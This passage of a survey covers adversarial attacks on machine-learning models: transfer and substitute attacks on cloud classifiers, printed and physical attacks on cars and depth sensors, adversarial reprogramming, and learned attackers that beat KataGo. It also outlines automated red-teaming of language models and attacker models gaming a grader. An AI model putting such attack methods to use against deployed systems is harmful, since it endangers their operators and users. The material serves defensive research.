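An attacker who cannot compute the target model's gradient can use another model's gradient to make adversarial examples and hope that they also fool the target. In the 2014 digit experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, the ordinary network's error rate fell from 89.4% on FGSM examples made with its own gradient to 40.9% on examples made with an adversarially trained network's gradient. The attack on the adversarially trained network was no weaker without direct access, with an error rate of 19.6% on the ordinary network's examples and 17.9% on its own.

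An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer also needs the two models to make the same mistake. When both models erred, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, but an RBF network, which is much less linear, did so only 54.3% of the time. That is still far above the 11% expected if each model picked among the nine wrong digits at random, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network is partly linear too. Some of the agreement may arise simply because a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0.

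Attackers can improve their chances by looking for a change that fools several of their own models at once. Goodfellow cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues with five image classifiers, in which changes computed on four of them reduced the fifth's accuracy to between 0% and 6%. Three of the five were versions of one design, ResNet, so the results for the other two, VGG-16 (6%) and GoogLeNet (5%), are more informative. The changes were large, typically about 17 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

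Adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model, such as support vector machines and decision trees. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), by Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Goodfellow, used this to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing which technique either company used.

### Substitute models

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) showed that adversarial examples transfer more reliably from a substitute trained to imitate the target than from a model trained on independent data. Papernot and colleagues sent inputs to the target, trained the substitute on the labels it returned, and computed FGSM examples on the substitute. Substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn. The researchers instead began with a few real digits and altered them in the directions in which the substitute's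 output changed fastest, because a copy most needs correcting there.

The researchers first attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service. They uploaded training images, and MetaMind gave them access to a model that was 94.97% accurate, without revealing its design or parameters. A substitute model built up from 150 digits was only 81.2% accurate, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it at a perturbation budget of 0.3. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was 67.0% accurate and the target still misclassified 78.72%. The attack can evidently work with a mediocre substitute, as long as the substitute is sensitive to the same changes as the target.

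Digit classifiers trained in the same way by Amazon's and Google's services were no more resistant to the attack. When it used 800 queries and a logistic regression as the substitute, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Both models were about 92% accurate on clean digits.

These rates are weaker evidence about commercial products than they seem. Papernot and colleagues attacked only models created for their own accounts, and told all three companies. A change of 0.3 per pixel is easy to see. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, the easiest kind of model to imitate and to fool. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on a more realistic target, Google's Cloud Vision service. It notes that Google trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of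 company data, whereas customers trained Google's Prediction API on their own data.

### Defending against substitutes

Limiting queries is an obvious countermeasure, and it works best against attackers who try to measure the target's gradient directly. At one slope per query, a 784-pixel digit would take hundreds of queries, and a 299-by-299-pixel colour photograph would take about 268,000. Measuring the gradient this way fails if the service returns only a label, because a tiny change hardly ever alters the label. A substitute model avoids both problems, since it can learn from labels alone and 800 queries are enough for any number of altered images. Papernot and colleagues warn that several users could share the queries between them, which would make the attack hard to detect. They found that larger inputs and more complex models raise the number of queries an attacker needs.

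Hiding a model's gradient does little to protect it, because an attacker can use the gradient of a substitute model instead. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another network, stopped FGSM attacks computed directly on the defended model, but adversarial examples computed on a substitute succeeded at every setting the researchers tried.

Adversarial training was more effective, but only with a large enough budget. The table shows the error rates of digit classifiers that Papernot and colleagues trained on FGSM examples.

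| Training budget | Attack budget | Error, FGSM on the network itself | Error, FGSM on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

At the smaller training budget, the attacker without access did better than the attacker with access, which is a symptom of gradient masking. At the larger budget, the difference almost vanished within the trained range, where both attacks worked only about 1% of the time. Beyond that range, the attacker with access did better. Both attacks take a single step, so the table does not show how well these networks would have resisted PGD.

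### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether an adversarial image still fools a classifier after being printed and photographed. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose parameters they had, and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the prints with a phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page.

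The table gives accuracy at a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, with 102 images in each test. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start. The least-likely-class method takes repeated steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. In the last column, the attacker chose images on which the attack had already succeeded with high confidence on the computer.

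| Attack | Clean images, photographed | Altered images, on the computer | Altered images, photographed | Chosen altered images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

The attack that did the most damage with digital images did the least once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues explain that repeated steps produce finer patterns, which depend on exact pixel values that printing and photography disturb. FGSM's coarse pattern survived almost intact. Choosing the most confident successes greatly helped the FGSM attack but backfired for the other two, probably because their most confident successes relied on the most delicate patterns.

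The network misclassified about two-thirds of the photographed FGSM images and a fifth of the clean photographs, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points. At a perturbation budget of 2, the difference shrank to 11 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few images.

Simulated changes to the images gave similar results. Altering brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones. In a separate demonstration, some prints fooled a phone app that ran a different model, although Kurakin and colleagues did not measure how often.

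They had not tried to make their patterns survive the camera, so an attacker who did should do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six printed images and a newer phone. Ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations did not survive printing. When the attack instead computed the loss from the model's predictions on photographs of the prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The same perturbations worked poorly as digital files. Six images is a small sample, but the result suggests that attackers can overcome printing distortion if they account for it.

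### Patches, stickers and altered signs

A moving car is harder to fool than a phone shown a printed image, because the car sees each object from many distances and angles. Some researchers argued that adversarial examples would therefore not trouble self-driving cars, since a pattern that works in one frame should fail in the next. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) contrasts this claim with RP2, a method that altered road signs and fooled a sign classifier at high rates in drive-by tests. Attackers using this kind of method look for a pattern that works across many views, even if it is less effective in any single one.

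Physical attacks do not keep to a small max-norm limit on pixel changes. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition by making large changes only to the pixels on a pair of spectacle frames. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a conspicuous patch that makes many classifiers report a toaster when it is in view. Anish Athalye and colleagues manufactured objects that fool a classifier from several angles. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a translucent sticker on the camera lens instead of altering the object. The sticker made a classifier mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most viewpoints. This attack requires access to the camera.

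### Tests on commercial cars

In most road-sign studies, researchers attacked models they ran themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. In the largest test so far, Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks on four recent car models from leading US brands, with less alarming results (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024, for the security conference NDSS 2025).

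All three attacks use stickers or posters to hide a sign from the car. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild them because none of the original teams had released code. The rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better on the models they were designed for. They designed each attack against two public sign detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars' own systems. They drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, from about 50 metres away and at 5 mph. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, each tested in three runs.

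The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between academic models. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, never worked, and one of the two that worked had a reported rate of only 18.9%.

The risk is uneven, which the average does not show. The only successes were two of the six attacks on one car's stop-sign function. That car made no mistakes reading speed limits, and the other three cars resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

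### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think memory explains much of the gap. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars they tested still acted on the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign once it detects it.

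Suppose that a car has k separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack fools it with probability p each time. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵏ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the system has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of approaches, and one that hides it 50% of the time succeeds in 0.1%. Memory helps attacks that create false signs, so a 10% success rate per chance produces a phantom sign in 65% of approaches. Real video frames resemble one another, so the chances are not independent and the true effect will be smaller. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, some reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

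The road tests support this explanation less well. The car that missed stop signs had a memory, and the only car without one recognised every stop sign. Something else must explain those results, perhaps that the cars' detectors differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to transfer.

The slow driving may also have helped the cars recognise the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but under five seconds at 25 mph, so it has fewer chances to see the sign at the higher speed. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure seems too high, because it includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

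### Repeated patterns and stereo cameras

Cars and robots also need to know how far away things are. Many use stereo vision, which compares the images from two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. The shift is called the disparity:

depth = focal length × distance between the cameras / disparity

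With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, an object 7 metres away has a disparity of 50 pixels. If its surface carries a pattern that repeats every 25 pixels, the left image also matches the right one at disparities of 25 and 75, which correspond to depths of 14 and 4.7 metres. The software cannot easily determine which depth is correct.

Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, tested this on RAFT-Stereo, a leading stereo network, with street scenes. The network estimated the depth of a small patch of plain repeated texture, placed 7 metres away, as 7.1 metres. Adding regular gaps between the repeats in both directions raised the estimate to 14.1 metres. Printed patches also misled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers the whole surface of an object with a texture that blends it into the background.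 It reports that the attack led a full driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

Sara Rampazzi's group, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida news release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026). The car behind judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They ran the tests in simulations and with a real vehicle at a controlled test site, but the release gives no success rates.

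Rampazzi points out that ordinary striped fences can cause the same error without an attacker, which makes them out-of-distribution inputs or simply hard ones. The group's defence therefore addresses the ambiguity instead of adding more striped images to the training data. For conventional algorithms, it detects repeated patterns and prevents the software from selecting the wrong match. For neural networks, the group changed the model so that it responds differently to such patterns. This seems sensible, because a network cannot learn to recover information missing from two matching images, though it can learn to use the rest of the scene.

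### Reprogramming a model

Unlike these attacks, which make a model fail at its own task, the one Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein describe in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) makes it perform a different task. They placed a small image, such as a handwritten digit, in the middle of a large patterned frame and gave the result to an ImageNet classifier. They had optimised the frame so that the classifier identified the digit using its first ten labels, one for each digit. The same frame works for every digit, so it acts like a program that takes the digit as input.

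Six ImageNet networks learned three new tasks in this way. Their accuracy was 97.6% to nearly 100% at counting squares, 95.0% to 97.5% at classifying unseen digits, and 58.6% to 69.1% at classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. They did equally well on digits with shuffled pixels, which look nothing like a photograph, so the frames cannot have relied only on a resemblance between the new images and the ImageNet ones.

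Reprogramming needs a nonlinear model. If x is the digit and θ is the frame, a linear model computes

score = v₁·x + v₂·θ

In a linear model, the frame adds a fixed amount to a class's score, whatever the digit is. It can make one class more likely, but it cannot change how the model weighs the digit's pixels. Ordinary adversarial examples work on linear models but reprogramming does not, so the linear explanation from 2014 cannot account for reprogramming.

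Adversarial training gave almost no protection against reprogramming. An adversarially trained network reached 97.52% accuracy on digits when reprogrammed, compared with 97.53% for one without this training. This is unsurprising, because the frame is far larger than any perturbation the network trained on. Most networks with random weights were hard to reprogram. Five of the six reached between 10% and 45% on digits, but the sixth reached 93%. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) mentions badly scaled random weights as a possible reason for the failures, so it is unclear how much reprogramming depends on what a network has learned.

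Elsayed and colleagues warn that attackers could use the method to steal computing power or to make a service do work that its owner forbids. The experiments fall far short of demonstrating such an attack. The attacker needed the model's parameters, and someone who has those can usually run the model without stealing computing power. A far smaller network would also have classified the digits better.

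### One mistake is enough

Test accuracy rests on the assumption that inputs arrive independently. If a filter makes one error per thousand images, ten thousand ordinary users who each send a different image will see about ten errors. An attacker who finds one image that the filter misclassifies and sends it ten thousand times will get ten thousand errors. Goodfellow calls this a "test set attack", and it requires no gradient or perturbation.

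He concludes that two models with the same error rate can differ in security. He would prefer the one whose mistakes are harder to find, less confident or less valuable to an attacker, or one that behaves randomly, so it does not always repeat a mistake. Randomness helps little if the attacker can retry without penalty. If a model errs on a certain input one time in five, the attacker needs five attempts on average. Randomness helps more when failure is penalized, for example when three rejected payments lock an account.

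Repeated attacks also give the defender a chance to respond. When the attacker has to move first, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them, and Goodfellow thinks the defender then usually wins. In his example, the attackers were websites that distorted the text in CAPTCHAs so that software could not read it. Researchers trained networks on the distorted text, and by 2013 the networks could read it. An operator who logs inputs and updates the model quickly may be in a similar position, at least against an attacker who keeps using the same trick.

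### Are small perturbations a realistic threat?

Goodfellow also co-wrote the best-known criticism of the field he had helped to start, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). In it, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that most papers on defences assume rules that no real attacker follows. Under these rules, the attacker is given a particular image and may make only tiny changes to it. They ask who would enforce such a limit. It makes sense only if a person will compare the altered image with the original, and in most attacks nobody sees the original.

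Their main example is the illegal streaming of a pay-per-view boxing match, where the streamer has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers just want to watch the fight and do not mind if the picture looks odd, so the streamer can crop it, add a large border or film a television screen. A filter that resisted every change of up to 8/255 per pixel would not stop a cropped video. Gilmer and colleagues report that people do stream fights in these ways. Streaming is the clearest documented case here of attacks outside research, since researchers carried out all the cloud, road-sign and depth attacks described above.

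Other attackers have even more freedom. A malware writer can change the program in any way that keeps it working. Someone giving a voice assistant a secret command needs a recording that does not sound suspicious, but listeners have no original to compare it with. Even this case requires special assumptions, such as an assistant that does not reply aloud and a person in the room whom the attacker must not alarm. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made a related complaint in their 2022 paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

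Elsayed and colleagues imagine an insurance customer who subtly doctors photographs of a damaged car so that a model overestimates the cost. This resembles the small-perturbation game in that the customer submits digital files, so the changes don't have to survive being photographed, and an employee may look at them. But the employee doesn't have the original photographs, so the picture only has to look like a plausible damaged car, which allows much larger changes than a max-norm budget does.

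Gilmer and colleagues add that an attacker may have an easier route than fooling the model. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down, which works on every car and on human drivers. A sticker has the advantage that passers-by may not notice anything that needs repair, but it is doubtful that this justifies the effort when the sticker fails on most cars.

Proponents of the small-perturbation game mostly present it as basic research. Goodfellow compares it to the fruit fly in biology, which is simple and convenient to study. The game's rules are clear, its results are easy to score, and it has proved extremely hard for defenders to win. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes is not safe against an attacker with the same access and more freedom. Small perturbations are therefore useful for finding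 weaknesses, but resisting them does not show that a model is secure.

Goodfellow had expected that some simple method would defend against the permitted perturbations and also protect against changes that are harder to measure. By 2018 the best results came from training directly on the permitted perturbations, and the protection did not extend to other changes. The 2018 criticism is therefore partly a response to this failed prediction, which later results on mixed types of perturbation have not supported.

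Whether a robust model is worth using also depends on how often attacks occur, because robust models make more mistakes on clean inputs. Goodfellow compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with one defended by adversarial logit pairing. If all errors were equally harmful, the defended model was better only when at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. That threshold relied on the defence's reported robustness, which later attacks on the released model reduced to almost nothing, so the real threshold would be higher. Few services can expect even 7.1% of their inputs to be attacks. But errors are seldom equally harmful, and an operator might accept many mislabelled photographs to prevent one fraudulent payment.

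## Networks trained to attack other models

Most of the attacks described so far search for a new perturbation for each input. A learned attacker is instead a network trained to cause errors in another model. In the simplest case, it takes an image and returns an altered copy. During training, the target model's parameters stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through the target into the attacker, much as a GAN's generator learns through its discriminator. After training, the attacker produces an adversarial example in one pass, with no further access to the target.

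A trained attack network is faster than PGD but less flexible. PGD computes fresh gradients for each attack, so it can immediately handle a new perturbation budget, a new target class or an updated model. A trained attacker may need retraining when any of these changes. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that a trained attacker produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for a slow optimisation-based search. If training the attacker took an hour, it would save time overall within about 330 images compared with the slow search, but only after at least 60 million compared with FGSM.

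### Adversarial transformation networks

The forerunner of that attacker came from Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*. They trained networks to alter digits by minimising

β · (distance between altered and original image) + (distance between the target's output and the desired output)

The desired output puts the attacker's chosen digit first and leaves the others in their original order. If the target ranks 3, 8 and 5 highest for an image and the attacker wants a 7, the desired ranking begins 7, 3, 8, 5. Keeping the rest of the order discourages unnecessary changes to the image. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 raised one design's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but made the altered digits look less like the originals.

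Each network could make the classifier output only one particular wrong digit, so a full attack needed ten networks. The attacks also transferred poorly. Attackers that succeeded 82.5% of the time against the classifier they had trained on succeeded between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time against four others, one of which had the same design. Attackers trained against three classifiers at once did better, succeeding 34.7% and 64.1% of the time against the two they had not trained on.

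One attacker network added nearly the same faint soccer ball to every ImageNet photograph. Baluja and Fischer hoped that a varied set of such networks would improve adversarial training, and proposed replacing each attacker once the target had learned to resist it. The repeated soccer ball points to a difficulty with this plan, because an attacker's training does not reward finding a second method once the first one works.

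### AdvGAN

Xiao and colleagues added a discriminator and called the result AdvGAN. Its generator G takes an image x and returns a perturbation G(x). The total loss has three terms:

L = L_fool + α · L_GAN + β · L_size

L_fool is the target's loss on x + G(x) when the attacker's chosen class counts as the correct answer, so it is low when the attack works. L_GAN is the usual GAN objective, with altered images in place of generated ones, and it pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. L_size is the average of

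max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

which is zero until the perturbation's Euclidean size exceeds a chosen limit c. If c is 2, a perturbation of size 1.5 costs nothing and one of size 3 costs 1. The weights α and β set how much realism and size matter compared with fooling the target.

The 2018 results are now mainly of historical interest because the target models were small. On undefended digit classifiers, with a max-norm budget of 0.3, AdvGAN's attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. This is odd, because requiring realistic images should make the target harder to fool. Perhaps the discriminator made training more stable. In a separate test on photographs, people compared altered images with the originals and picked the altered one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, about the rate expected from guessing. But each pixel changed by at most 0.01, and changes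 that small are hard to see whatever method produces them.

AdvGAN's black-box attack improved on the fixed substitute models of the previous section. Xiao and colleagues repeatedly retrained the substitute on the target's outputs for the generator's latest images. This raised the success rate from 10.3% to 78.5% against one CIFAR-10 network and from 13.3% to 81.8% against another. Evidently, a substitute trained only on ordinary images imitates the target poorly on the altered images that the attack depends on.

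Adversarial training stopped most of these attacks. Attackers trained on an undefended network fooled PGD-trained versions 5.6% to 12.6% of the time on digits and 20.8% to 29.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. These figures overstate the defence's strength, because the attackers were trained without information about it. In a direct attack on a public PGD-trained digit classifier, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93%, only slightly below the 89.3% that Mądry's group reported under its own strongest attack. An ordinary search is usually good enough when gradients are available and take little compute. AutoAttack, the standard test since 2020, contains no learned attacker.

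### Beating a superhuman Go program

Learned attackers are more useful when an attack takes many actions in a row and the attacker cannot compute a gradient through the target, as in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of search steps per move, called visits, is a measure of how much computation the program uses to choose a move.

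Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that win by playing ordinary legal moves. An attacker began with random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on any position, but not access to its parameters.

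The first attacker, trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then trained a second attacker against the repaired version of KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where a move can take over an hour on expensive home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

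Amateurs beat this attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. The attacker plays Go badly and wins only by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell just one move before it lost the ring. A person can see that the ring is in trouble and save it.

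People can also learn the attacker's strategy, whereas no person could compute or apply a pixel perturbation by hand. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

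### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings on the board. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, had written that the early improvement was mostly in positions a few moves before the capture, so a player who set the trap earlier could probably still succeed.

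Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each. The table shows the attackers' win rates.

| Repair | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
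| The same with newer positions added, May 2024 version | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against a learning attacker | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against a learning attacker | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against a learning attacker | Separately trained ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

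The gift attack was new. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. More search made this mistake less common, but the ring attacks often worked even against a great deal of search.

The nine-round repair used repeated adversarial training. In each round, KataGo first trained until it no longer improved against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were against itself, to preserve its general skill. In every round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training against, and it kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds.

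The separately trained attacker had not played any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much compute as the defended KataGo. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, whereas the original attacker had won 97% at that setting against an undefended program. Further training did not help. The nine rounds therefore gave substantial protection to a user who can run a long search, at least against attackers with limited compute. The attacker from the last round did much better at high visits, but its training used 26% as much compute as KataGo's.

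The third repair changed the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and so might fail to recognise a ring of stones that covers half the board. A vision transformer lets distant points influence one another directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to top human level and found that it had the same weakness. Without any new training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play instead, because a program that plays only against opponents with its own habits may never explore the positions it misjudges.

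Ju, Wu and colleagues later reported a more promising result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, using a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed one 23.91% of the time. But this attacker had not trained against either network. KataGo's first repair also did well against the original attacker and failed once the attacker could adapt, so the mixed network still needs to be tested against an attacker that can adapt to it. Both networks also learned from human games, so it is unclear whether the design would help a program trained by self-play.

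### What the training attacker has to cover

Repeated training against a learned attacker hardens a model if the attacker finds the kinds of attack that real opponents will use, or kinds similar enough for the model to generalise to them. Suppose a model fails on 1% of attacks of the kinds it trained on and 60% of attacks of other kinds. If 95% of opponents' attempts are of familiar kinds, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 4%. An opponent who notices which attempts succeed will switch to the unfamiliar kinds, and the rate will rise to 60%. The learned attacker therefore has to cover the attacks opponents could use after they adapt, a much wider range than they use now.

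The Go experiments did not meet this condition. All nine attackers used rings, and each began from the parameters of the one before, so the search stayed close to where it had started. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's training on one variant did not carry over reliably to the next. Covering more of them by brute force would take a lot of compute, because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. This is consistent with the small amount of compute used for the separate attacker, which is measured against all of the defended program's training.

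Go should have been an easy case for defence. The attacker has only a few hundred legal moves at each turn, KataGo is far stronger than any human, and better defence need not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, since the aim in every game is to win. But the test favoured the attacker in one respect, because KataGo stayed frozen while the attacker could play unlimited games against it. A program that detected repeated losses and kept learning could be harder to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest studying such defences.

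Another proposal is to train against a varied population of opponents, though evidence from other games suggests that this helps only somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that population methods made agents in a two-player game harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of them in more than half its games. *GARIP* (2026) keeps a self-playing agent close to a running average of its past strategies, which is meant to stop it from cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. This made agents less exploitable in Connect Four and Othello, but in a tiny game where self-play did not cycle, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit.

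### Automated attackers for language models

Developers of language models use the same loop. An attacker model writes text meant to make a defender model break its rules, and a grader decides whether the attack succeeded. Training rewards the attacker for successes and the defender for correct behaviour under attack, and the two continue to train against each other. A learned attacker suits text, as it does Go, because the inputs are discrete. A word cannot change by 0.01, so there is no direct equivalent of an FGSM step.

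In *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker chooses when to submit its final attack and receives no reward if the attack is invalid. Without this validity check, it could earn rewards for text that the grader wrongly accepts but that would be useless to a real attacker. The experiments compare attackers that keep learning with frozen ones, some of which could query the defender before attacking. Defenders trained against learning attackers improved fastest and became the most robust. This fits the image experiments of 2014 to 2017, where a defence against one fixed attack often gave little protection against the next.

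*GPT-Red* also addresses the problem of the soccer ball and the rings. Preliminary runs used a single defender. Adding many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, rewarded the attacker for finding each one's weakness, so it was less likely to settle on one attack that worked against all of them. The nine-round Go experiment used only one defender at a time. A more varied set of defenders helps the training attacker cover more of what opponents might try, but the attacker can only find weaknesses that those defenders have.

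Gains are largest on the kinds of attack used in training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a defender against a learned attacker, then tested it on a fixed set of hostile prompts and against attack methods that could adapt to the finished model. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often. The defender still withstood them much better than models trained by other methods did, and its lead was especially large against readable text, the main focus of its training. Its lead was narrower against other attacks, which may reflect both their unfamiliar text and the access some of them have to the model's parameters.

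These comparisons are all somewhat less demanding than the test KataGo failed. A robustness score means more if it comes from a new attacker trained against the finished model from a different starting point, and if the developers report how much compute that attacker needed. The 4% and 81% win rates in Go came from the same attacker at two search settings, so either figure alone would have been misleading.

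Latent adversarial training avoids training an attacker at all. It perturbs the numbers inside the network instead of the input:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ within the budget of loss(h(x) + δ) ]

Here h(x) is the network's internal activity at some layer, and passing the altered activity through the remaining layers gives the loss. This activity varies continuously even when the input is text or a Go position, so a gradient search like PGD works on it. Tseng and colleagues suggest using the method to reduce the computation needed to find attacks, which would allow training against many more of them.

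Every attack on a model's input acts through the model's internal activity, so in principle this training could protect against inputs that nobody has thought of. It could also waste effort on internal states that no input can produce. A bound on the changes to h(x) does not restrict what an opponent can type or play, so developers would still have to test the finished model with real inputs from an attacker that adapts to it.

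## The dual-use argument, premise by premise

A dual-use technique can serve both protection and harm, and adversarial methods plainly fit that description. It is tempting to draw a stronger conclusion, that research on attacks does more harm than good and that researchers should publish less of it. That argument needs four premises:

1. Attack and defence use the same computation.
2. Attack is easier than defence.
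3. Publishing attacks helps attackers more than defenders.
4. Disrupting a model in use is harmful.

Each of the four premises is true in some cases, but the argument works only if all four are true of the same case, which happens less often than it seems.

### The same computation, with different access

The inner step of adversarial training searches for the change to an input that raises the loss most, and an attacker who has the model's parameters would run the same search. CleverHans, an open-source library that Goodfellow helped to write, is an example of this overlap. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes how an engineer passes the output of an attack function to the training function, which then averages the loss on altered and unaltered images. Version 2.1.0 contained eleven attacks and one defence.

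Attackers and engineers run the computation on very different scales. Attacking one photograph with ten PGD steps takes ten gradients. Training on 50,000 photographs for 100 rounds, with ten attack steps and one update for each photograph in each round, takes 55 million. The engineer does this only once, while an attacker has to compute new gradients for each photograph, though one photograph may be enough.

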